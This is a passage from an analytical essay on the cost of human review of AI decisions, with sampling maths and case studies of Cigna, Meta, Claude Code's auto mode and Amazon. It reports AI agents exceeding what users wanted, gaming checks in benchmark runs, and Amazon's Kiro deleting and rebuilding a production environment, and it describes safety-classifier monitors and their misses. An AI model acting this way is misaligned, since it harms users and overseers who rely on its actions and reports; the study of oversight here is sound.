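### When the pile grows too

Total review time depends on the number of decisions as well as the minutes for each. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, compares how fast this load and reviewers' capacity grow in fields where anyone may submit, such as patents and court filings. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, a single improvement only delays the day when the load exceeds capacity. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays that day by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. A saving like the law students' 26% would delay it by about 14 months.

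If tools instead keep improving and halve the minutes per review every year, reviewers can keep up with any volume that less than doubles each year. Naito's growth rates are assumptions, but volumes can jump. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. To handle that surge with the same staff, examiners would have had to cut the time per application by 63% at once.

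### The minutes that remain

Tools shorten some parts of a check much more than others. Suppose a three-minute check consists of two minutes of searching, which tools halve every year, and one minute of understanding the case and deciding, which they don't shorten. After three years the check takes 75 seconds, rather than the 22.5 it would take if tools halved all of it every year. It costs 83 cents, and the break-even error rate is 0.33%. The fixed minute alone costs 67 cents, so the break-even rate can never fall below 0.27%. If the machine's error rate starts at 2% and halves every year, review stops paying in the third year, whereas it would still pay if the whole check had halved too.

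The one-minute figure is invented, but reviewer tools do leave some review time. Part of it goes on picking up the case. In *DeputyDev* (2025), the tool's developers report a fall of up to 28.8% in average code review time, but every review still has a fixed overhead whatever its size, mainly from switching from other work. More of the time goes on working out what the decision was for. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 56% that they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Automatic tests don't help much with that because, as Liang puts it, knowing whether an output is correct doesn't tell you what the correct output is.

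In a small example from Ahuja's study, an answer key wrongly put a client above a legal threshold. Two models that had classified the client correctly lost marks, and a third that made the same mistake as the key looked perfect. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error by noticing that a result looked implausible. It is hard to see which tool would have shortened that step.

Naito adds the time it takes to act on a judgement, for example to write a reasoned rejection or revise a treatment plan. This time doesn't shrink as the machine gets more accurate, because it depends on how many outputs need a response. Somebody also has to answer for the result. A reviewer who signs a refusal should be able to explain it to the family whose claim she refused, so she has to understand it herself. Firms can cut this time too, but then the review becomes superficial.

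Some critics object that a reviewer who relies on AI no longer provides an independent check, and the evidence partly supports them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases the AI had got wrong, and a bonus for accuracy didn't fix this. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two AI models from the same family share blind spots, so together they miss nearly as much as either does alone. A reviewer who adopts the AI's view has the same problem. In the running example, if a tool halves the minutes but the reviewer then catches only 20% of errors instead of 50%, the break-even error rate rises from 0.8% to 1%, so the check is less worth buying even though it costs less. But raters who saw only search results and quotations did no worse than unaided ones when the AI was wrong, and the law students caught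 most of the AI's mistakes. The order matters as well. The German software raised its alerts only after the radiologist had reached a conclusion, so the alerts couldn't influence the first reading.

### Who does the checking

An expert may be faster but still cost more per check, as in Catalini and colleagues' verification cost disease. If she takes half the time and earns three times as much, her check costs $3.00 instead of $2.00. Her check may still save the firm more, because she may catch more errors. If she finds 90% of errors and the ordinary reviewer finds 50%, her check breaks even when the machine errs on 0.67% of decisions, and the ordinary reviewer's breaks even at 0.8%. When the machine errs on 2% of decisions, the expert's check saves the firm a net $6.00 and the ordinary reviewer's saves $3.00.

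Tools may push firms towards using experts, because they remove the searching, which a beginner could do, and leave the reviewer with the judgement. If the 22.5-second check in the third year needed somebody paid $80 an hour instead of $40, it would cost 50 cents instead of 25, and the higher pay would cancel the saving from one of the three halvings.

Tools can also give more help to less experienced people. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the most senior readers weren't the fastest. The table shows mean seconds per scan.

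| Reader | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 81.0 | 70.2 | 13% |
| Senior residents | 58.2 | 50.1 | 14% |
| Junior residents | 70.0 | 50.1 | 28% |

With the software, the junior residents read as fast as the senior ones. If a junior's hour cost $40 and a consultant's $160 (both figures are invented), an assisted reading would cost 56 cents from the junior and $3.12 from the consultant. The consultant would have to catch far more cancers to justify the difference, and she might. For insurance claims, a firm could well give juniors the tool and keep experts for the cases juniors can't settle. That would also give juniors some of the routine practice Catalini and colleagues expect automation to take away, as long as they work out their own answer before seeing the software's.

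## What if people check only some decisions?

Review's share of the cost can shrink to almost nothing if people check a fixed number of decisions instead of all of them. Checking fewer decisions saves far more than checking each one faster. But a firm can use a small random sample only to estimate how often its machine errs, and nearly all the errors go uncorrected. If a firm can't accept those errors, it can have the machine pass doubtful cases to people, who then do more of the work than the number of cases suggests.

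### Random samples and the rule of three

If an insurer picks 3,000 of its AI's decisions at random, a person checks them, and none is wrong, the insurer can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of drawing 3,000 correct decisions would be only 5% (0.999 to the power 3,000). In general, *n* random checks without an error give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. By this rule, 100 operations without one are compatible with a risk of up to 3%.

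The rule doesn't depend on the total number of decisions, so 3,000 checks are enough for a million decisions or 100 million. At $2.00 each, the checks cost $6,000, which is $0.006 per decision for a million decisions and $0.00006 for 100 million. With a machine cost of $0.02 per decision, review makes up 23% of the total cost for a million decisions and 0.3% for 100 million. The cost ratio falls from 101 when people check everything to 1.3 for a million decisions and 1.003 for 100 million.

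Review's share of costs falls as volume grows, because the computing bill grows too and the review bill doesn't. If computing gets cheaper and volume stays the same, the share still rises. For a million decisions at 0.2 cents of computing each, computing costs $2,000 and review costs $6,000, or 75% of the total. But a firm that reviews spends only 0.6 cents more per decision than one that doesn't, which few buyers would notice. Small firms gain less, since an insurer with 10,000 claims would pay 60 cents a claim for the same assurance.

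### How much a clean sample proves

A sample of 3,000 checks is often too small. A single error in the sample raises the upper limit on the estimated error rate to about 0.16%, and even a machine that errs on 0.01% of decisions has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000.

Reviewers also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for studying the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms when they report none. If reviewers catch only half the errors, 3,000 clean checks show that the error rate is below 0.2%, and the insurer needs 6,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. With such reviewers, it would take 750 clean checks, or $1,500, to show that the error rate is below the firm's break-even rate of 0.8%, where checking no longer pays for the firm. Showing that it is below society's rate of 0.08%, where stopping is also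 good for everyone else, would cost $15,000.

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular kind of claim. If flood claims are 1% of the total, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and 30 correct rulings show only that the error rate on flood claims is below about 10%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes how to give assurances about several groups at once by splitting the permitted 5% chance of a false assurance among them. To show that the error rate is below 0.1% for each of ten kinds of claim, the insurer needs about 5,300 checks per kind, with no errors found. The 53,000 checks would cost $106,000, or 10.6 cents a decision over a million decisions.

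According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule of three also requires independent events and a constant probability. The result from a random sample of last month's rulings applies to that whole month, even if the errors came in clusters. It doesn't apply to next month if the insurer switches models or a storm brings new kinds of claims. Consecutive rulings are a poor substitute for a random sample, because 3,000 from one quiet week may share the same few circumstances.

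The insurer therefore has to keep sampling. Suppose its AI decides a million claims a month, people check 100 a day, and a faulty update raises the error rate to 5%. If reviewers catch half the errors in the claims they check, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one on the first day. By then the AI will have decided about 1,700 claims wrongly.

### Mistakes that a sample leaves in place

If a machine gets 0.1% of a million rulings wrong, that makes 1,000 errors, and a sample of 3,000 rulings will contain about three of them. The other 997 or so customers with wrong rulings benefit only if the firm learns something from those three, such as that the machine misreads a certain form, and reopens similar cases.

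Checking only some decisions is acceptable where mistakes are small, like a badly chosen photograph in a shop, or where the firm can easily undo them, like a letter in the wrong folder. It isn't acceptable where the harm is large and immediate, as with a wrong drug dose or a large payment to a fraudster. A wrongly refused insurance claim falls in between, because the insurer can reverse it, but only if somebody notices.

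In the German breast screening study described earlier, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the software tagged as normal in the AI group. A random sample of 3,000 of those scans would have missed all 20 about two times in three. If nobody had read the tagged scans, the 20 women would have been given the all-clear. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the programme's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything.

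### Passing doubtful cases to people

A firm can also let the machine act when it is confident and send the other cases to a person, which engineers call routing or escalation. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if a model knows its chance of being right, the best policy is to apply the firm's break-even rule to each case. With a $2.00 check, a $500 error and a reviewer who is always right, the model should escalate any case where its chance of being right is below 99.6%. But models judge their own chances badly. The eight models in the study were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition, and the accuracy at which they began to act alone ranged from 53% to over 90%. Training one model to work through the costs step by step made its choices nearly perfect, but only if the prompt stated its likely accuracy.

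A firm that checks only doubtful cases never finds the mistakes its AI makes with high confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that people check every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. An error found above the threshold raises it sharply, because that error represents many that nobody saw. If people spot-check one confident decision in 20 and the firm wants at most 10% of errors to go uncaught, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error among the doubtful cases lowers it. The method guarantees the firm's limit on uncaught errors over the long run, even if conditions change, but it assumes that the reviewer is always right.

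Whether a firm can stop most human review as its machine improves depends on the target it sets. If it promises that at most 10% of the machine's errors will go unchecked, it would have to check 90% of decisions at random, however rare errors are. A good confidence score lowers that figure. If it promises that at most 0.1% of all decisions will be unchecked errors, it can stop checking, apart from spot checks, once the machine's error rate falls below 0.1%. Gibbs and colleagues give methods for both targets.

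People may still have to check most decisions even when AI screens them first. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested this on questions about financial reports. One AI component answered, another scored the answers, and experts marked a pilot set to determine which scores could be trusted. With errors among released answers limited to 5%, the system released about 24% of answers without review, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. At $2.00 a check, sending the other 76% to people would reduce the average review cost only to $1.52 per answer. The share released had risen from 2.5% as experts marked more answers, but the 5% limit is guaranteed only for the system whose answers they marked.

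Scoring each decision for bias can direct reviewers better than chance. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest bias scores found 55% of the candidates whom the system had harmed, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. Reviewing only the top 1% found half of them, so the next four percentage points added little. The other 45% of harmed candidates were among the unreviewed decisions.

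Cases can also reach people too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in August 2024. An AI agent handled standard chats, and an algorithm passed failing ones to a person. When the algorithm passed on a chat because the agent had hit a technical limit, the person preserved the quality of service. When it did so because the customer was frustrated, the person did less well, partly because workers sent fewer messages and made less effort to solve the problem. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer was angry, did better.

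### Why routed cases hold more of the labour

The cases that a machine passes on tend to be the ones that take longest. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, a paper about automating companies' internal approvals, expresses the effect as an accounting identity. In slightly changed notation, it is

φ = *q* + Cov(*T*, *e*(*T*)) / *M*

Here φ (phi) is the fraction of the original labour that went into the cases now routed to a person, and *q* is the fraction of cases routed. *T* is the time a person used to spend on a case, *M* is the average of *T*, and *e*(*T*) is the chance that a case of that length is routed. The covariance, Cov, is positive when longer cases are more likely to be routed, and φ is then larger than *q*. If length made no difference, the covariance would be zero and φ would equal *q*.

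Suppose an insurer's checks take three minutes on average, but the hardest 20% of claims take six minutes and the rest take 2.25. Checking 100 claims then takes 300 minutes, of which the hard ones take 120. Sending only the hard claims to people removes 80% of the cases but only 60% of the labour, so φ is 40%. Each hard claim may also take longer than before, because the reviewer has to work out what the machine did and why it couldn't decide the claim. If the time rises by half, to nine minutes, 60% of the original labour remains.

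The table compares these cases at a machine cost of $0.02. The figures are illustrations.

| What people check | Review cost per decision | Review cost share |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | $2.00 | 99.0% |
| The hardest 20%, at six minutes | $0.80 | 97.6% |
| The hardest 20%, at nine minutes | $1.20 | 98.4% |
| 3,000 claims at random out of a million | $0.006 | 23% |

Sending a fixed fraction of cases to human reviewers only delays the rise in review's share of costs. The share will keep rising unless the machine handles a growing fraction of cases alone.

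Canale's full account also includes the checks that people still make on ordinary cases, the correction of errors, and the upkeep of the system. In an invented example, a firm has 140 full-time staff reviewing cases, and routing sends people 23% of the cases, which take 47% of the labour. The firm then needs 44, 85, 89 or 169 staff, depending on the other terms in the account. With 169 staff, human work has risen by a fifth even though about three-quarters of the cases are automated, so a high automation rate doesn't guarantee a saving.

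Reading times from the German breast screening study support the identity, because the scans that the software didn't tag as normal took more than their share of the reading time. Extra work can also appear at other stages. Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each scan and send disagreements to arbitration. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, lists trials and simulations in which AI did half of the initial reads. The number of scans sent to arbitration fell by 21% in one of them and rose by 305% in another. In Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving the number of scan readings had only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. Reading takes 30 to 60 seconds per scan and is only part of their job.

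### Spending a limited review budget

A firm with a fixed number of reviewers has to decide which kinds of decision they should check. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, minimises the total cost of supervision while keeping the quality of the output above a set level. The cost for each kind of task grows with the square of the amount of supervised work. The solution gives each kind of task a weight proportional to

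σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) is the fraction that the machine gets right before anyone corrects it. The weight is 0.25 when the machine is right half the time, peaks at 0.32 when it is right 75% of the time, and falls to 0.10 at 99%. Azevedo's reasoning is that checks on a very good machine rarely find anything, while a very weak machine produces so much to redo that checking it gains little.

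The formula leaves out the cost of a mistake, so it is a doubtful guide for an insurer. To avoid losses, an insurer would start by checking the task with the highest product of error rate, chance of catching an error and cost per error. That could well be a task the machine gets right only half the time.

Azevedo's formula for the minimum review rate is more useful. If people check a fraction *r* of decisions and correct a fraction *d* of the errors in them, quality rises from σ to σ + (1 − σ)*dr*. To reach a target quality *Q*, the firm therefore needs

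*r* ≥ (*Q* − σ) / ((1 − σ)*d*)

In the paper's example, the machine is right 55% of the time, reviewers correct 65% of the errors in the decisions they check, and the target accuracy is 80%, so people must check at least 85% of decisions. If the insurer's machine is right 99% of the time and reviewers catch half the errors in the claims they check, reaching 99.2% accuracy requires checking 40% of claims. Reaching 99.5% requires checking all of them, and exceeding it requires better reviewers or a better machine. Measuring an error rate takes a fixed number of checks, but correcting enough errors to meet a target requires checking a fixed fraction of decisions. The cost of correction per decision is therefore the same at 100 million decisions as at one million.

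Review can also hide how much review the firm needs, which Azevedo calls masking. If the machine is right 67% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who looks only at the finished work might conclude that the reviewers are unnecessary, and accuracy would fall to 67% once they left. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave the machine 36% too much authority. The simulations share the theory's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real firms. Still, a firm can address the problem at little cost by saving the machine's original ruling next to the reviewer's and judging the machine by the original.

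## What has happened to review where machine decisions became cheap?

Firms in insurance, social media and software have cut human review heavily, mostly because they wanted to save staff time or launch products sooner, or had found that their machines made fewer mistakes than their people. None of the best-documented cases shows that cheaper computing caused the cuts. Where people still check, as in much code review, they are not keeping up with the volume. Amazon reportedly tightened human approval after a series of outages.

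### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna kept its reviewers but cut the time they spent on each claim to almost nothing. In 2023 the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A program compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. The doctors then signed the refusals for mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay routine claims faster.

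Cigna allowed far more time for expensive treatments. According to a later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP, the company's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a decision on whether to cover a treatment before the patient has it. Medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. At that pace the 300,000 refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 doctors working full time for two months, instead of 100 hours. The claims on the list were mostly for tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore spent its doctors' time where the most money was at stake, roughly in line with the break-even rule.

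Before the list existed, Cigna often paid small claims without looking at them. Paying was cheaper than refusing, which could cost a few hundred dollars because staff had to enter the claim, a nurse had to screen it and a doctor had to review it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim, which is less than a full review would have cost.

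So nobody examined these claims before or after the change, but Cigna went from paying them to refusing them, which shifted the cost of its mistakes to patients. Cigna expected only 5% of those patients to appeal. One patient appealed over a $350 blood test, and another Cigna doctor rejected his first appeal. He won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor read his file.

The cost of doctors' time drove this change. The price of computing can't have, because looking up a diagnosis in a list already cost next to nothing when Cigna adopted the system in the early 2010s. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built it, told the reporters that having doctors review every refusal would mean hiring many more of them. His team had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, a rival insurer, and executives described others across the industry. These systems may have spread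 through competition, or because managers took a profitable idea with them when they changed jobs. Cigna probably kept the doctor's signature because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

### Fewer reviewers at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has taken people out of much of its review, starting with its own products. For years its staff assessed almost every new feature before launch for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements to meet. The team then confirms that it has met them.

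Meta more likely made the change to reduce delays than because of the price of computing, since even a week of a reviewer's time costs little compared with building a feature for billions of users. The change lets product teams release updates sooner, and Allyn and Bond name competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one of the forces behind it. People don't pay to use Facebook or TikTok, so the two compete on features and speed rather than price. The cost-share argument leaves out delay, but a reviewer who takes two days can hold up a launch however little she earns.

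Meta also gave product teams a say in whether a person reviews their projects. People still assess projects with new kinds of risk, and others if the product team asks, but Meta judges those teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions and audits those that no person has assessed. If Meta audits only a sample, most of the errors go uncorrected.

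In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer, told staff that moving from manual reviews to a more automated process had made its compliance work more accurate. He also thought technology could now handle the routine work, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025).

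Meta then turned to content moderation, where people judge whether posts break its rules. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more of this work to advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of them. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review by the middle of the year, and Meta was aiming for nine in ten on some types of content by December.

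The company's stated reason is accuracy. In its tests, the new models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If those results hold, there is no reason to pay people to judge the same posts from scratch, whatever computing costs, though people checking the models' rulings might still catch some errors.

A model can also make fewer mistakes than people overall but more in some languages. Suppose people get 5% of posts wrong in every language, and a model with 13% fewer mistakes gets 4.35% wrong overall. The model could still get 10% wrong in languages that make up a tenth of all posts if it got 3.7% wrong in the rest. These numbers are invented, but Meta employees describe a similar problem. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Guardian interviews in which employees complained that the models miss nuance, particularly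 outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the outside monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. These figures don't settle the dispute, because the group can count only the takedowns it hears about and some of them may have been correct.

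The Financial Times' sources said the motive was money. They expected the change to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI, which Meta denies. If they are right, Meta cut reviewers so that it could spend money from its moderation budget on expensive computing for AI.

Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). In its March announcement, Meta kept people for the highest-stakes decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

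### Approvals that users barely read

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had turned this off. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

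By then users were giving most approvals out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they accepted 97% of approval requests, and that a quarter of sessions started in a mode that skipped the requests. By June about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by five percentage points every five weeks.

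A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding human review to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

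In the running example, the break-even error rate is 0.8% if the reviewer catches half the errors, 2.9% if she catches 13.6%, and 8% if she catches 5%. Reviewer fatigue can therefore make review no longer worth paying for, even if computing costs and the machine's accuracy stay the same.

Anthropic sells the product and gains when it runs for longer, so its evidence should be treated with some caution. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and programmers who did might have looked harder. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

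Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports less favorable results for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who checked every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

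Users push back more often on bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single requests. A rejection doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake, since she may have changed her mind, but it does show that somebody read the plan. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, which use auto mode, still have engineers review the finished code. People in these firms now check a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

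However, reviewers are more likely to take shortcuts when each check covers more work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic tests of single parts). An agent can depart from its plan or pass a test without doing the job. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of research on AI in software development, reports that agents gamed the checks in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks.

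Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about the situation when she has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models on people's responses, so careless approvals could teach the next model that bad actions are acceptable.

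### Code review falls behind

Most programming teams still have people review finished changes, and changes now queue for that review. Bhati reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated the effect of each generation of AI tools. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Agents that work by themselves raised it by 180%, but they raised the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases (versions that reach users) by only 30%.

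Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to a weak link. Machines write code faster, but people still have to turn it into something a team can ship. If reviewers worked the same hours while commits grew by 180%, they would have to cut a three-minute check to 64 seconds. If they still spent three minutes on each, nearly two-thirds of the commits would have to wait or ship unread. But review can't account for the whole gap. Some of the extra commits probably belong to experiments nobody meant to release, and a team may have no use for more releases.

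Programmers at Google also spend about an hour of active work getting each of their changes from the request for review to final acceptance. A programmer who sends five changes a week spends about five hours on this, and one who sends 180% more would spend about fourteen. Google uses AI to suggest edits that answer reviewers' comments, which removes some of the back and forth.

People also throw away much of what agents write. In SWE-chat, Stanford's collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the agents' code survived into users' commits, and users corrected, interrupted or otherwise resisted the agent in 44% of its turns. This takes a lot of human judgement, but it happens while the code is being written and doesn't appear in any count of reviews. But in 41% of sessions the agent wrote virtually all the code that the user committed, and in those sessions the final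 review may be the only time a person reads it.

A 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked heavier AI use with faster delivery and less stable software. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, but hurried review would produce this pattern.

So far, code review is therefore a counterexample to the cost-share argument. When writing code became much cheaper, many teams accepted delays in response. Others, like the Pi project, turn work away. The German radiologists described earlier also kept reading the scans their software had tagged as normal.

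Bhati doubts that teams can keep having a person read every line of every change, because this limits the agents to the speed of the readers. Bhati recommends matching the check to the risk, so that a change to documentation gets a light check and a dangerous change gets separate security scans, tests written by people and a trial release to a few users.

### Amazon adds a signature

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours after a software code error, and customers couldn't complete purchases. Soon afterwards the company told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted code changes, according to Techzine's summary of a Financial Times report. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI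 assisted changes".

An earlier failure shows more clearly what an agent can do unchecked. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a cost calculator used by its cloud customers. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the calculator's environment, leaving the calculator unavailable for 13 hours, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. A person who read the proposed command might well have stopped it.

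It is less clear that AI caused the larger outage. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's internal documents listed AI-assisted changes alongside other factors, and Amazon described the meeting about the incidents as routine, according to 3DTested's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*. Job cuts may also have contributed. Amazon eliminated 16,000 corporate roles in January, and several engineers told the Financial Times that layoffs had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day.

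The new rule is easy to justify because a shop that can't take orders for six hours loses far more than a few senior engineers cost. Whether it works depends on numbers Amazon hasn't released. A senior engineer can properly review 20 AI-assisted changes a day, but one with 200 is in the same position as Anthropic's testers after their fiftieth request. Nearly all code may soon be AI-assisted, so the rule could cover almost everything junior engineers write.

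### What drove the changes

The table sets the reasons that the companies gave beside other pressures on them, and adds a judgement on how far cheaper computing contributed.

| Case | Reason given | Other pressures | Contribution of cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's bulk refusals | Faster payment of routine claims | Cost of doctors, savings on claims | None, because matching claims to a list was already cheap |
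| Meta's risk reviews | Simpler, more consistent decisions | Speed of launches, rival apps | Small beside the cost of delay |
| Meta's moderation | Fewer mistakes | Staff costs, spending on AI | Probably some, since models must read huge numbers of posts |
| Claude Code's approvals | Tired users, better safety | Longer unattended work, more output | Probably some, since a model checks so many actions |
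| Amazon's sign-off | Outages | Job cuts | Only indirect, if cheap tools led to more code |

No case isolates the effect of falling machine costs. For language models, the price of a given level of performance fell in the same years that accuracy rose, and a single new model often brought both changes. A company that replaced moderators in 2026 could have been responding to either. Cheap computing probably mattered most where a model took over the checking itself. Anthropic's classifier, for example, examines every action that its simpler rules don't settle. To save money, it first gives a one-word verdict on each action, then reasons at length only about those it flags. Checking a coding session this way would have been expensive at 2023 prices.

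None of these firms dropped review because a cheaper rival was taking its customers, either. Cigna and Meta were already among the largest companies in their industries when their managers chose to cut review. That fits the milder version of the cost-share argument, in which firms stop reviewing without anyone going out of business, but it doesn't support the claim that only firms without reviewers survive.

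The selection of cases is also skewed. Reporters learned about Cigna and Meta from leaked documents and unhappy employees, and about Amazon because its shop went down. A firm that kept its reviewers wouldn't make the news, nor would one that dismissed them and had no trouble.

Better evidence would be firms' own records, for one kind of decision, of how many they made, how many a person checked, how long the checks took, how often the machine was wrong, and what the computing cost. Some of these records exist. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had cleared.

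The cleanest test would be a price cut on an otherwise unchanged model, which would lower the machine cost for customers who pay by the token but not for those on a flat subscription. If the token customers then checked fewer decisions and the subscribers didn't, falling machine cost would be the likely cause.

Anthropic came close to running a similar test on the price of machine checking. On August 7, 2026, it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's tokens but kept charging business customers on its Enterprise plan. A week later it made auto mode the default for subscribers, which would have swamped any effect of the price. Anthropic could still look up how many subscribers gave up manual approval during the week in between, when only the charge had changed.

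## Can law keep review in place?

Law can keep people checking decisions even when checking makes up nearly the whole cost, but only if it requires a check on each decision, binds every competitor and is hard to satisfy with just a signature. Few current laws do all three. The EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to step in, and the EU's data protection law mostly gives people a human review if they ask for one. Some American states come closer by requiring a clinician to make the decision whenever a health insurer refuses care.

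### A duty that binds every firm

If a law requires a three-minute check on every decision, no firm can undercut its rivals by skipping it. With the check costing $2.00 and the machine $0.02, every firm pays $2.02 per decision, and competition pushes the price down to about that level instead of two cents. Review makes up 99% of the cost, but customers have no cheaper rival to switch to. This is Baumol's Proposition 3, with a legal duty holding the ratio of checks to decisions constant.

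Buyers bear the cost of the duty, and much of it is invisible because it comes from decisions that are never made. The table shows this for buyers who spend $200,000 a day whatever the price, in a market where prices equal costs. Their daily loss is $200,000 × ln(price with the duty / price without it), which includes both the extra they pay for decisions they still buy and the value they lose on decisions they give up.

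| Machine cost | Price with the duty | Review cost share | Decisions a day with the duty | Decisions a day without it | Buyers' loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $4.00 | 50% | 50,000 | 100,000 | $139,000 |
| $0.20 | $2.20 | 90.9% | 90,900 | 1 million | $480,000 |
| $0.02 | $2.02 | 99.0% | 99,000 | 10 million | $923,000 |

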